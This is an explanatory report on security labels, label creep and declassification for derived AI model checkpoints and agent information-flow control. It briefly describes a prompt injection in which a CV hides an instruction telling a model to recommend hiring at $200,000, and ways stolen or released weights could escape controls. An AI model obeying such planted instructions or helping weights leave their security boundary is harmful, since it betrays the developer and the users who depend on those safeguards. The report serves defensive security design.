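# Label creep, declassification and the sensitivity of derived model checkpoints

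## What is a security label, and what would one on a model checkpoint protect?

A security label is a mark on a file, message or program that records how sensitive it is, and therefore where its contents may go. Governments and armed forces have long stamped paper with words such as Secret and Top Secret. In the 1970s computer scientists turned the practice into exact rules that a machine can enforce. Under these rules, whatever a program makes from several pieces of data takes a label at least as high as each of theirs, which stops secrets from leaking through copies and summaries. This also causes label creep, in which labels rise as data mixes until most things in the system carry a high one, unless somebody has the power to lower them. Security engineers call lowering a label declassification, or downgrading.

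Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, face this problem with a newer kind of file, the model checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers usually make new checkpoints from an existing one by training it further, compressing it, using it to teach smaller models or blending it with other models. If the original deserves a high label, someone has to decide how to label each new checkpoint. They risk making a harmless model awkward to use if the label is too high, or exposing what the original's label protected if it is too low.

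### Levels, compartments and joins

A company might have three levels (Public, Internal and Restricted, in rising order) and one compartment, Customer, for anything derived from customers' conversations with its staff. A level marks how sensitive something is, while a compartment marks what it is about, so an engineer may have clearance for Restricted files but not be allowed to read customers' messages. Each label consists of a level and a set of compartments, which here is either empty or {Customer}, so there are six possible labels.

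One label is at least as high as another if its level is at least as high and it includes every compartment the other has. In symbols, (L₁, C₁) ≤ (L₂, C₂) when L₁ ≤ L₂ and C₁ ⊆ C₂. Some pairs have no order, such as Restricted without the compartment and Internal with it, because Restricted is the higher level but only the Internal label includes the compartment.

If an analyst writes a memo from one file of each sort, the memo needs a label at least as high as both files' labels. The lowest such label is their join, (max(L₁, L₂), C₁ ∪ C₂), which here is Restricted with Customer and is higher than either file's label. A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a join, and also a highest label that lies at or below both. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) showed that a few mild assumptions are enough to produce a lattice. The most important is consistency,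 which means that if data may move from A to B and from B to C, then it may move from A to C, since a program could move it in two steps anyway.

The number of possible labels in a lattice grows quickly as levels and compartments are added, but the number in use grows much less. Four levels and eight compartments allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, but Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, describes a lattice of that shape, based on common military practice, with only 21 of them in use.

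The central rule is that information may flow only to an equal or higher label. To enforce it, the system labels running programs as well as files. In the Bell-LaPadula model, a program may read only files at or below its own label and write only to files at or above it. A program that can read a Restricted file therefore cannot write to an Internal one. This applies regardless of what the program actually does because, as Sandhu explains, nobody knows in general what a program does with its inputs, so the system has to assume that everything it reads ends up in everything it writes. A training run fits that assumption better than almost any other program, since its output depends on all of its data in ways that nobody can fully trace.

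"Flow" is also broader than copying. For Denning, information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second. Her example is a line of code that sets b to zero if a is zero. If b did not start at zero, anyone who looks at b afterwards can tell whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. By that standard, information flows from a large model to a small model that learns from its answers, even though no weights are copied.

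### Why ordinary permissions fall short

On most computers, the owner of a file instead decides who may read it, and the system checks each request against the owner's list. This is called discretionary access control, while the label rule is a form of mandatory access control. Under the *discretionary access control (DAC)* entry from NIST, the US standards body, someone with access may pass the information on and choose the security markings of new files. Under NIST's *mandatory access control (MAC)* entry, only users or programs with explicit privileges may do either.

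Sandhu shows the weakness with three users. Tom lets Dick read a private file but does not want Harry to see it. Dick copies the contents into a new file, which he owns, so he can let Harry read it against Tom's wishes. This could happen even if Dick is loyal, because a text editor supplied by Harry could contain hidden code that makes the copy and opens it to Harry. Suppose instead that Tom and Dick have Secret clearance and Harry has none. The editor can read the private file only while it runs at Secret, so any copy it writes is also Secret, and Harry cannot open it. If Harry also had Secret clearance, the levels would not help, and Tom would need a compartment.

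Myers and Liskov explain in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* that ordinary permissions help prevent the release of data but do not control how it spreads after someone has read it. They also point out that the stricter rule can be too restrictive. Taken literally, it would forbid customers to read a Restricted model's answers, and every practical system has some trusted way to relax it.

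Licences on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hint at what happens when people label their own derivatives. Whoever uploads a model there also fills in its licence. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on the site and found that licences drift from restrictive to permissive as one model descends from another, sometimes departing from the parent's terms. A licence is not a secrecy label, and the uploaders were not guarding secrets. Still, this drift is the opposite of label creep, and it suggests that labels might also loosen if a developer let each team label its own checkpoints.

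### Four ways to make one checkpoint from another

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing checkpoint, called the parent, on new data, such as records of support calls. It usually changes the weights only a little. A developer can also leave the parent unchanged and train an adapter, a separate and much smaller set of weights that the software adds to the parent's when the model runs. The adapter doesn't work without the parent.

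Quantization shrinks a model file by storing each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. Many slightly different values round to the same number, so nobody can restore the original weights exactly from the smaller file. The simplest methods round all the weights in one pass. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) add a short round of training on about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). During this training, the compressed copy learns to match the output of an uncompressed model.

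Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. Panferov and colleagues ran Apertus, an open model with 8 billion weights, over 1.7 trillion tokens of text. At each position they saved the 256 most likely next tokens with their probabilities, then trained students of roughly 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion weights mainly to reproduce those probabilities. Together, these steps took less than 12% of the computation used to train the teacher. A student can also learn from the teacher's written answers alone.

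Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic. In the simplest case, each weight of the new model is the average of the two corresponding weights. The models must have the same architecture (arrangement of layers) so that each weight has a counterpart, but a shared architecture is not enough. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that averaging works well for models fine-tuned from one shared checkpoint and usually fails badly for models with separate training histories. Two separately trained networks may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging mixes unrelated units. If L caps the curvature of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean loss of the two models by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where θ₁ and θ₂ are their weights. Models with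 a recent common ancestor have similar weights, so the possible increase in loss is small.

A model's descendants multiply quickly. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of a single IBM model across five generations. Five of its eighteen direct children were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized copies. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the site records four relations between a model and its base (finetune, adapter, quantized and merge) but has no entry for distillation.

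### A parent and four derivatives

This report uses one invented example from here on. A developer has a parent model, P, labeled Restricted. P has one trillion weights of 16 bits (two bytes) each, so its file is 2 terabytes (TB). The developer makes four things from P.

| Derivative | What goes into it | Label by the join rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy, about 0.5 TB | P (Restricted) | Restricted |
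| Customer-support adapter | P (Restricted) and support transcripts (Internal, Customer) | Restricted, Customer |
| Small distilled model | P's answers (Restricted) to public questions (Public) | Restricted |
| Average of P and Q, 2 TB | P (Restricted) and Q, a published model of the same architecture (Public) | Restricted |

No result is labelled below Restricted, and the adapter, a small file that does nothing without P, gets the highest label. Whether the average of P and Q works depends on whether they share an ancestor, but the join gives it the same label either way. To judge whether these labels make sense, we need to know what P's label was protecting.

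### What a thief would want

A label on P would most obviously protect its capabilities, whether dangerous or merely valuable, but other files can have the same capabilities. RAND, the American research organisation, focused on defending weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they are the end product of all the computation, data and research that went into a model. Someone who steals them avoids that investment. The thief needs only the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a US cent per thousand tokens. In the Apertus work, Panferov and colleagues found that their compressed chat models kept 90 to 104% of the originals' average accuracy on four standard tests, even though compression had changed the weights.

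The exact weights are worth protecting separately. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone who has the file can build on that investment. Weights also contain evidence of which model they came from. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes a fingerprint computed from the weights that stayed between 0.999 and 1.000, on a scale where 1 is a match, after quantization, merging and the removal of up to 30% of the weights. It also held for a distilled model, but that model was compared with the one whose weights it started from, not with its teacher. RAND notes that files of several terabytes are easier to keep from leaving unnoticed, so size gives the exact weights some protection. A 4-bit copy of P loses three quarters of that size, and the protection that comes with it. RAND's list of 38 routes to theft includes distillation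 and extra copies with weaker security.

A label on a checkpoint would also protect the training data. Models can memorise passages and repeat them, so a checkpoint may reveal text that its developer never meant to publish. How much it reveals depends on what the model was trained on, not on how capable it is, so a weak model trained on customer transcripts may be a worse leak than a strong one trained only on public web pages. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's newer report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies similar reasoning to a company's research secrets. It advises developers to review any use of highly sensitive research notes as training data and to keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary as the notes, which is close to a plain-language version of the join rule.

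The same report deals mainly with design know-how, the techniques that make models better or cheaper. Such insights have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by roughly a factor of three each year. Most of them are in code, documents and people's heads, but access to the weights can reveal some. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish sharply between stealing weights and stealing insights. A thief can use stolen weights at once, but needs chips, data and engineers to exploit a stolen insight, which can then help build several generations of models. An insight also loses its value once a rival discovers it, unlike a dangerous capability.

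Finally, P's developer trained it to refuse certain requests as a safeguard. RAND warns that a thief could use stolen weights without restrictions or monitoring. Monitoring runs on the developer's own servers, so it doesn't cover a stolen copy. Refusals are part of the weights and are copied with them, but the new owner can train them away. Here the developer worries that a derivative might lack the refusals, not that outsiders might learn about them.

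### Why one level is too few

A single label such as Restricted reflects only the level of the most serious of these five concerns. RAND's scheme is similar. For companies that want protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", with criteria that cover both competitive harm and security risk. Two files can therefore have the same label for different reasons. If someone later asks to lower the distilled model's label, a reviewer won't be able to tell from the label alone whether P was Restricted for its skill in biology, for a clever training method or for the private text in its data. This matters because a student model could easily lose one of these and keep another.

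The same report treats some of these concerns separately. It says a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth of RAND's five security levels and its algorithmic insights only at the second, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. A label could also keep such concerns separate. Denning describes lattices in which each label is a set of properties, such as medical, financial and criminal records, and the join of two sets is their union. A developer could mark P in this way for capabilities, exact weights, memorised data and design know-how, and consider each mark separately for each derivative.

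Safeguards do not fit even that scheme, because they concern integrity. IAPS's *AI Integrity* describes integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise how a system behaves. Secrecy rules stop information from moving down to less secret places, while integrity rules stop untrustworthy material from moving up into trustworthy ones. Sandhu shows that if one label serves both purposes, with "high" meaning both secret and trustworthy, a program can read and write only at its own level, so nothing moves between levels. He therefore uses two labels, one for each purpose. A copy of P fine-tuned on unchecked data would then keep its high secrecy label but get a lower integrity label.

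## Why do labels drift upward until everything is highly classified?

As data mixes, secrecy labels rise and integrity labels fall, because one secret input makes the output secret and one untrustworthy input makes it untrustworthy. Label creep is the rise in secrecy labels. It follows from the definition of the join, the operation that combines the inputs' labels.

### Labels can rise but not fall

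Write ℓ(x) for the label of a file x, and ⊔ for the join. If a program makes y from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, the join rule gives

ℓ(y) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ).

A join is by definition at least as high as every label that goes into it, so ℓ(y) ≥ ℓ(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ. If someone later uses y to make z, then ℓ(z) ≥ ℓ(y), and so ℓ(z) ≥ ℓ(xᵢ) too. The same step works for any number of generations, so no file ever has a lower label than any of its ancestors. Only someone with the power to lower labels can change this.

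Denning also shows that the order in which a program combines its inputs doesn't affect the join. Joining the same label twice adds nothing either. A file's label therefore depends only on which original sources appear in its ancestry, not on how much of each it contains. For example, a model trained on ten trillion public tokens and one Restricted memo is labeled Restricted.

The same reasoning covers things that change over time, such as a running program or a log. When one of them takes in new data, its new label is the join of its old label and the data's label, so the label can only stay the same or go up. In the company with three levels and a Customer compartment, a label can rise at most three times, and once it reaches Restricted with Customer, it stays there.

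### How quickly they rise

The proof shows that labels cannot fall, but how fast they rise depends on how many inputs each artefact (any file or model that somebody makes) combines. Suppose 5% of a company's source files are Restricted, and staff make each artefact from n source files chosen independently at random. The artefact stays below Restricted only if all n source files are below Restricted, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ.

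| Number of inputs | Chance of staying below Restricted if 5% of sources are Restricted | Chance if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | under 0.001% | 5% |

Combining three artefacts that each have 20 separate inputs produces one with 60, so an artefact can reach that number without being a large project. Marking fewer files as Restricted delays the rise in labels but does not stop it.

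Compartments accumulate in the same way. If a company had eight compartments, each applying independently to 5% of files, an artefact with 60 inputs would inherit any given compartment 95% of the time and all eight 69% of the time. Few employees would have clearance for all eight.

Assuming independence usually overstates the problem, because secrets tend to cluster. If the Restricted files all went into the same 5% of artefacts, the other 95% would stay below Restricted however many inputs they had. How far labels drift therefore depends heavily on how a company arranges its work, and most of the remedies below rely on that.

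### The high-water mark at the Pentagon

Military users ran into label creep in the 1960s. The System Development Corporation, a spin-off of RAND, had built ADEPT-50, which let people with different clearances share one IBM mainframe. It had four levels, from Unclassified to Top Secret, and up to 16 compartments. In 1969 its security designer, Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described how it labelled new files. The system kept a running level A and a set of compartments C for each session, and updated them whenever the user opened a file f:

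A(e) = max(A(e−1), A_f) and C(e) = C(e−1) ∪ C_f,

where e counts the files opened so far. A started at the lowest level and C started empty. Weissman called the pair the high-water mark, after the ring that water leaves around a bathtub. A new file took the value of the mark at the moment the user closed it, so someone who read a Secret report and then typed an unrelated note in the same session ended up with a Secret note.

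The rule was a compromise between operations staff, who feared too many overclassified files, and security officers, who feared too many underclassified ones. Weissman wrote that the scheme rarely underclassified files but "tends to overclassify" those a user created late in a session. The mark could not rise above the session's clearance, which was the lower of the user's and the terminal's, and it reset to the lowest level at the next login.

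Marvin Schaefer wrote the mathematical version of ADEPT-50's security model and commuted weekly to the Pentagon to help its users. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir written decades later, he recalls that the policy confused and frustrated them. Their worst problem was that they would create or change a file, close it, and then find they could no longer access it. As Schaefer remembers it, the file's label was the join of the labels of everything opened in the session, and its access list was the intersection of those files' lists, so it soon shrank to a single person.

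Landwehr (1981) gave a kinder assessment in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, calling the system's interface acceptable to its users. But Landwehr credits that judgement in a footnote partly to conversations with Schaefer and Weissman, so it is hardly independent. The memoir is more specific about what went wrong, although it relies on an old memory.

Landwehr was concerned that routine overclassification leads to routine downgrading. If staff often lower labels because most are too high, a mistaken or malicious downgrade is hard to notice. Label creep can therefore weaken security as well as slow people down.

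ADEPT-50's users put up with label creep and still didn't get full protection. Files that already existed kept fixed labels, and Denning pointed out that a program with Top Secret clearance could copy what it had read into one labeled Unclassified.

### Fixed labels and floating labels

The model that Bell and LaPadula (1973) began to develop in *Secure Computer Systems* closes that gap by blocking the write. It also forbids any change to a file's classification while the file is in use. In a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) gave each program a current level, which may be lower than its user's clearance. The rules on reading and writing apply to the current level, so any file that the program can both read and change must be at exactly that level.

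Existing labels no longer change under this model, but upward drift continues through new files, because a program that has read a Secret file can then write only to files labeled Secret or higher. Landwehr concluded that the model's main problems came from blocking many operations that are in fact secure. Builders could either accept severe limits on what their system did or rely heavily on trusted programs that are exempt from the rule.

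Other systems let the label float upward as a program reads. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2015) describes and extends one of them, LIO, a library for the programming language Haskell. LIO keeps a single current label for all the data a program holds. Reading data labelled l raises the current label c to c ⊔ l, and the program may then write only to places labelled at least that high. The program can read whatever it needs, but it has fewer and fewer places to put the results. Buiras and colleagues define label creep as the point where the current label is too high for the program to do anything useful.

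One example is a web application that keeps a public log. Sooner or later, an error message will contain something private that a user typed. If the log's label is fixed, the system cannot record the error. If the label can rise, the log becomes secret, and the people who used to read it lose access.

### Coarse tracking and untaken branches

Labels rise faster when a system tracks data in large units. After an LIO program reads a secret, it cannot write even an unrelated constant such as 42 to a public channel. ADEPT-50 tracked whole files, and Landwehr notes that a paper document usually takes the level of its most secret paragraph. Finer tracking helps with documents that have separate paragraphs, but much less with a language model. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) explain that any token in a prompt may influence any token in the answer, so a cautious system ends up marking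 nearly everything the model writes, a problem they call taint explosion.

Implicit flows, in which a secret affects a variable by deciding which branch of a program runs, push labels up as well. Denning discusses a short program, due to the computer scientist J. S. Fenton, that defeats simple tracking. It has a secret a, which is true or false, and two public variables, b and c, which both start as false:

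1. If a is false, set c to true.
2. If c is false, set b to true.

Suppose the system raises a variable's label only when the program writes to it. If a is true, the program skips the first step, so c stays false and public. The second step then sets b to true, and b stays public because that step depended only on c. If a is false, the first step makes c true and secret, so the program skips the second step and b stays false and public. Either way, b ends up equal to a with a public label, so anyone who can read b learns the secret.

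Denning's solution is to work out in advance which variables a branch could change, and to raise their labels whether or not the branch runs. Here c becomes secret on every run, and so does b, since its value depends on c. This removes the leak, but the system now raises labels even on variables that the program did not change.

Tracking labels while a program runs therefore tends to cause label creep. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg list this among the drawbacks in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, along with slower programs and the risk of security errors during the run. They prefer to analyse the code beforehand, which can prove that certain outputs do not depend on a secret. Programmers rarely do this, partly because it can make software much more expensive to develop. It would do little for a training run, since the finished weights do depend on all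 of the data.

### Logs, scores and small models

P's developer would probably notice the drift in ordinary files before noticing it in checkpoints. A program that continues P's training has to read P's weights, so everything it writes to its log is Restricted, including measurements of how well training is going and warnings that a chip has overheated. A technician with Internal clearance could not read those warnings. If all of the company's training runs send their logs to one searchable store with a single label, the whole store becomes Restricted when P's run first writes to it.

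Some of these labels are right. Training logs often include samples of the model's output, and a sample could repeat a customer's words. But the join rule gives the same label to the sample and the overheating message because the same program wrote both.

P's score on a public exam is also Restricted, because it depends on P's answers. A table that compares P with nine published models takes P's label, and so does a budget memo that cites the table. One score reveals almost nothing about a trillion weights, but the join rule ignores how much an output reveals. Replacing the score with an alert that goes out only if P fails would not help, because staff who receive no alert would know that P had passed.

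Small research models are the most awkward case. Suppose a team trains a model with 100 million weights to compare two training recipes. The text is all public, but a colleague used P to pick out the better-written pages. Because that choice depends on P, the small model is Restricted, the same label as a parent 10,000 times its size. Even without P, if 5% of the company's data sets are Restricted, a team that drew on 60 data sets would have only a 5% chance of a lower label.

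If most files are Restricted, most staff need Restricted clearance to do their jobs. The company could clear more people, but the label would no longer separate P's weights from a budget memo.

### Slowing the rise without lowering a label

A developer can take several measures before it needs anyone to lower a label, and the simplest is to split the work. A small separate program could watch the chips for overheating without reading P's weights or the training log, so its messages could stay Internal. ADEPT-50's users could have done something similar by starting a new session for each task. Splitting requires extra programs and copies of data, and somebody has to decide in advance which data belong together. Anyone who needs data from both sides of a split still has to work at the join of the two labels.

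LIO has a command for this, called toLabeled. The programmer gives it a task and a label l. LIO runs the task separately, and the current label may rise as far as l while it runs. LIO then restores the previous label and returns the result in a sealed container labelled l. The main program can store the container or pass it on, but its own label rises if it reads the contents. A scheduling program at Internal could use toLabeled to run an exam on P, file the sealed Restricted score and go on to the next job. However, it could not use the score to choose that job, which is often the reason for running the exam.

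LIO also has a clearance, which is a ceiling on the current label, like the session clearance in ADEPT-50. A program with a ceiling of Internal can still write Internal files because LIO stops it from reading anything higher. This prevents the label from drifting upward unnoticed, but the program fails when it needs Restricted data.

Letting the system adjust labels automatically can make label creep worse. Buiras and colleagues added a feature that raises the label of any variable a program is about to lose the right to change, and found that it could leave every such variable with a label that was too high. They then added a version in which the programmer declares which variables' labels may rise, but the program loses the ability to write to the others.

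AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and search, can also pass secrets along without reading them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called FIDES that stores a tool's result in a variable if reading it would raise the label on the agent's conversation. The agent sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool. With security rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent on a standard test when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. With the rules switched off, its extra machinery reduced performance by 6.3%.

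The method suits tasks in which the same steps work whatever the data contain, such as forwarding a report unread. An agent carrying out a to-do list needs to know what is on it. In that case, FIDES can ask a second model, which has no tools, to read the variable and answer in a fixed format. FIDES can then give the answer a lower label because the format is restricted, but this is already a form of declassification.

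Another approach is to pass on labels only from the inputs that influenced the output. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) credit Siddiqui and colleagues with a version of this for language models. If a model receives 20 documents and would have given the same answer without the Restricted one, the answer might not need to be Restricted.

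Štorek and colleagues measure influence in bits, by slightly changing the model's internal representation of one section of a prompt and seeing how much the next-token probabilities change. In their main example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to recommend hiring them at $200,000. The instruction contributed 82 bits to the model's recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the rest of the prompt. This example is about integrity, but the same measurement works for secrets.

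They proved that the measure does not understate the flow for small changes around a given prompt, but the proof does not cover a prompt in which the secret passage is very different. Someone also has to choose how many bits are few enough to ignore. Denning's definition counts any effect as a flow, so ignoring small ones gives up part of the join rule's guarantee, and small leaks could add up over thousands of answers. The approach would also be hard to extend to training, because it measures one output of a model with fixed weights, while a document in the training data can affect every answer the model gives.

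A developer can instead keep sensitive data out of the shared weights by building a modular model. The customer-support adapter is a simple case. The developer never trains P on the transcripts, so only the adapter needs the Customer compartment, and staff without that clearance can use P alone. A larger design could have many modules, each trained on its own data, with software that loads only the ones a user has clearance for. An answer's label is then the join of the labels of the components that produced it.

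A drawback of separate modules is that they cannot learn from one another's data. P is better at customer support only when the adapter is loaded, and merging the adapter into P would produce a single model labelled Restricted with Customer. If the software uses a secret to decide which module to run, that choice is an implicit flow. A module that depends on P also remains Restricted, so modularity limits the spread of the compartment but not of the level.

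### How far can design go?

Gregory and colleagues tested how much label creep a good arrangement can prevent. They simulated teams of AI agents that work on a shared task by calling tools and sending one another the results. The simulation has two labels, high and low, and no way to lower a label. Calling a sensitive tool introduces the high label. Each agent has a lasting memory, so an agent that handles high data stays high from then on, even if it only passed a message along.

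The tasks were over 9,000 random sets of 4 to 20 tool calls, in which some calls needed the results of others. In the main experiments, five agents with tools worked in nine different networks. These were a mesh, in which every agent has a link to every other, a ring, a star with an orchestrator in the middle, a hierarchy with managers, and five random networks. For comparison, the researchers also gave each task an ideal network, with direct links exactly where the task needed them. The utility loss of a task τ on a network G is

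L(τ, G) = (tool calls that introduce or run under a high label) / (all tool calls),

and the excess loss is L(τ, G) minus the loss on the ideal network. A loss of 0.5 means that half of the calls were high. A security policy might block such calls or might let them through, so L measures the spread of labels and only indirectly the work that a team would fail to do.

With one sensitive call per task, the excess loss grew as tasks got longer. With four sensitive calls out of 20, it was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh did as well as the ideal network. Across the nine networks, denser ones tended to lose less utility, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between utility loss and density (the share of possible links that exist).

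Loss tended to be lower in networks with more links because the simulated agents send data only when a task requires it, and in a sparse network the data has to pass through other agents on the way. In the star network, the orchestrator relays messages between the agents, and after it has relayed one high message, everything it relays becomes high. Loss also rose with the average number of steps between agents, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. Because there were only nine networks, these figures are better evidence about which designs do well than about how much a given change would help.

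Someone has to monitor each link, and a mesh of five agents has 10 links while a mesh of twenty has 190. Going from five agents to twenty reduced the loss because each agent's memory was separate from the others', but in the networks that improved most, the number of links grew with the square of the number of agents. Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise. They gave each possible link a 30% chance of existing, and the resulting network performed nearly as well as the mesh. With five agents, that network had 7 of the 10 possible links, so there were only three fewer to monitor.

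Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents, such as a single banking agent, reduced the loss in every network, which fits the earlier point about clustering. The ideal network benefited more than most of the ordinary ones, so the gap between them widened.

None of these designs removed the loss. Even on the ideal network, a call that introduces sensitive data is high, and so is every call that uses its result. If 10 of a task's 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least half. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent the loss and that such systems also need a way to declassify.

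The study simulated agents making abstract tool calls, with no language models or checkpoints, but its reasoning about intermediaries applies to some of the developer's problems. The shared log store behaves like the star's orchestrator, and so does P when staff use it to filter everyone's training data. The developer could keep a separate store for each label, or filter public text with a public model. This would help files and small models that don't really need P. The 4-bit copy, the adapter, the distilled model and the average with Q would still be Restricted under the join rule, because P is an input to each of them under any arrangement.

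## Who or what may lower a label, and how is that lowering made safe?

Lowering the label on any of these four derivatives requires an exception to the join rule. Sabelfeld and Sands (2007), in *Declassification*, describe ordinary programs that could not work without such exceptions. One publishes the average of a set of secret salaries, another releases a secret once a customer pays for it, and a third checks passwords. Even a failed login reveals that the password is not what the user typed. All three break noninterference, the strict form of the label rule, which says that nothing a public observer sees may depend on a secret.

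### Trusted subjects

Bell and LaPadula's model lets a system's designer exempt some subjects (users and programs) from the rule against writing to lower labels. These subjects are called trusted. McLean restates this formally in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, where S is the set of all subjects and the designer picks a subset S′ that must obey the rule. The subjects outside S′ are trusted. A trusted program still needs clearance for everything it reads, but it may then write what it has read to a file with a lower label.

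Rushby (2001), in *Security Requirements Specifications*, explains that no overall specification limited what trusted subjects did, and that there was no effective way to calculate how a system containing them would behave as a whole. The operating system also has limited ability to control a trusted subject, which is a reason to analyse the subject's code for possible violations (Shaffer, 2008). "Trusted" therefore means that security depends on the subject, whether or not it is trustworthy.

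The exception is also the obvious place to attack. Under the label rule, an ordinary program that has read P's weights cannot write to a public file, even if an attacker controls it completely. The program that sends P's answers to customers is exempt, because its job is to read Restricted weights and write Public text. If a customer finds a request that makes it send a block of weights instead of an answer, the label system will let the weights through.

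### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands sort the research on declassification by four questions: what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They warn that a rule about one of these can leave a gap in another. For example, a shop might let its payment software record at most four digits of a card number per purchase. The rule limits what is released but not who picks the digits, so an attacker who can ask for different digits each time gets all sixteen in four purchases. Rules for P could have similar gaps.

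| Question | A possible rule for P | A gap that the rule leaves |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Only exam scores may go out, as whole numbers | A requester asks for thousands of specially designed exams |
| Who? | Only the model team may release anything made from P | Someone tricks the team into releasing more than it intended |
| Where? | Files leave P's storage only through one release program | The release program accepts any file |
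| When? | Notes on a training method may go out once a rival has published the method | The notes also describe methods that nobody has published |

### What: escape hatches and permitted functions

Sabelfeld and Myers proposed delimited release, a definition that limits what a program may reveal. The programmer marks certain expressions as escape hatches. If two runs start with the same public data but different secrets, and every escape hatch has the same value in both, then a public observer must see the same thing in both runs. The observer can therefore learn only the values of the escape hatches about the secrets.

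Banerjee and Naumann (2006), in *A Logical Account of Secure Declassification*, apply a policy of this kind to an electronic wallet. The wallet's balance h is secret, while the price k and the shop's takings l are public. The program may reveal whether h ≥ k, since the shop has to know whether the payment went through, but nothing else about h. This version passes:

```
if h ≥ k then
    h := h − k
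    l := l + k
```

The next version puts the same step in a loop, where n is the number of binary digits in h, and it fails:

```
l := 0
while n > 0 do
    k := 2^(n−1)
    if h ≥ k then
        h := h − k
        l := l + k
    n := n − 1
```

With a balance of 13 and n = 4, the loop tries prices of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The wallet can pay 8, 4 and 1, so l ends at 13. Each step reveals only whether the wallet can afford one price, but together the steps reveal the whole balance. P's developer would make the same mistake by letting the requester set the pass mark for an exam and then announcing whether P had passed. Seven well-chosen pass marks are enough to find any whole-number score from 0 to 100.

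Delimited release concerns what an observer could work out in principle, so it does not distinguish between a secret and a reversible scrambling of it. Sabelfeld and Sands show that a program can release the scrambled version, then the secret itself, and still satisfy the definition. A developer who marked an encrypted file as an escape hatch might therefore permit far more than intended. For checkpoints, this strictness is often right. Permission to release the average of P and the published model Q is in effect permission to release P, even though the average looks like a new model. Anyone can double the average and subtract Q to get P back, apart from rounding errors.

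Li and Zdancewic (2005), in *Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference*, put the permitted releases into the label itself. Each label is a set of functions that give a public result when applied to the secret. In one example, the label permits only a comparison of the lowest 64 bits of the secret's hash (a scrambled summary of fixed length) with public data. A program that makes this comparison may publish the result. If it instead divides the hash by 3 and keeps the remainder, the remainder must stay secret, because no permitted function turns it into a public result. The join of two labels allows only the releases that both allow. The resulting guarantee, which they call relaxed noninterference, is that public results depend on the secret only through the permitted functions.

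P's label could permit a single function in this way, such as the average score on a fixed exam of 1,000 questions. The average would be Public, while each answer would stay Restricted. But a permitted function can still reveal a lot if people use it often. Sabelfeld and Sands note that someone allowed to compare a secret with any value they choose could eventually learn all of it, though more slowly than if it were published.

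### Counting bits

A developer can measure the leakage from repeated releases in bits. If a program's output depends only on the secret and has N possible values, one run reveals at most log₂ N bits. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 therefore reveals at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, and a thousand such scores reveal at most about 6,700. P's file contains 16 trillion bits. Sabelfeld and Sands describe work by Clark and colleagues that sets an upper bound of this kind on what a program leaks. A developer could set a limit in bits for each team and stop releasing scores to a team that had reached it.

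Such a limit works well against theft of the exact weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, proposes a physical cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The cap should prevent theft even if other defences fail. At one megabyte per second, P's file would take 23 days to copy out, although the 4-bit copy would take only six.

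The number of bits in a release is a poor guide to what it is worth. The 4-bit copy has a quarter of P's bits but may have nearly all of its abilities. If P chooses from about 130,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a million tokens of its answers amount to a millionth of the file. Those answers could still include the dangerous procedure that the developer most wanted to keep secret. Li and Zdancewic preferred functions to numbers because comparing quantities of leaked information is often meaningless.

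A model's small size also gives little reassurance that it hasn't memorised a given text. A model with 100 million 16-bit weights has room for 1.6 billion bits, equivalent to 20,000 ten-kilobyte memos. That limits how much of the training data it can hold in total, but it could still have memorised any particular memo.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a more useful limit for training data. It applies to a procedure M that involves chance, such as a training run that produces a set of weights. Let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible outputs,

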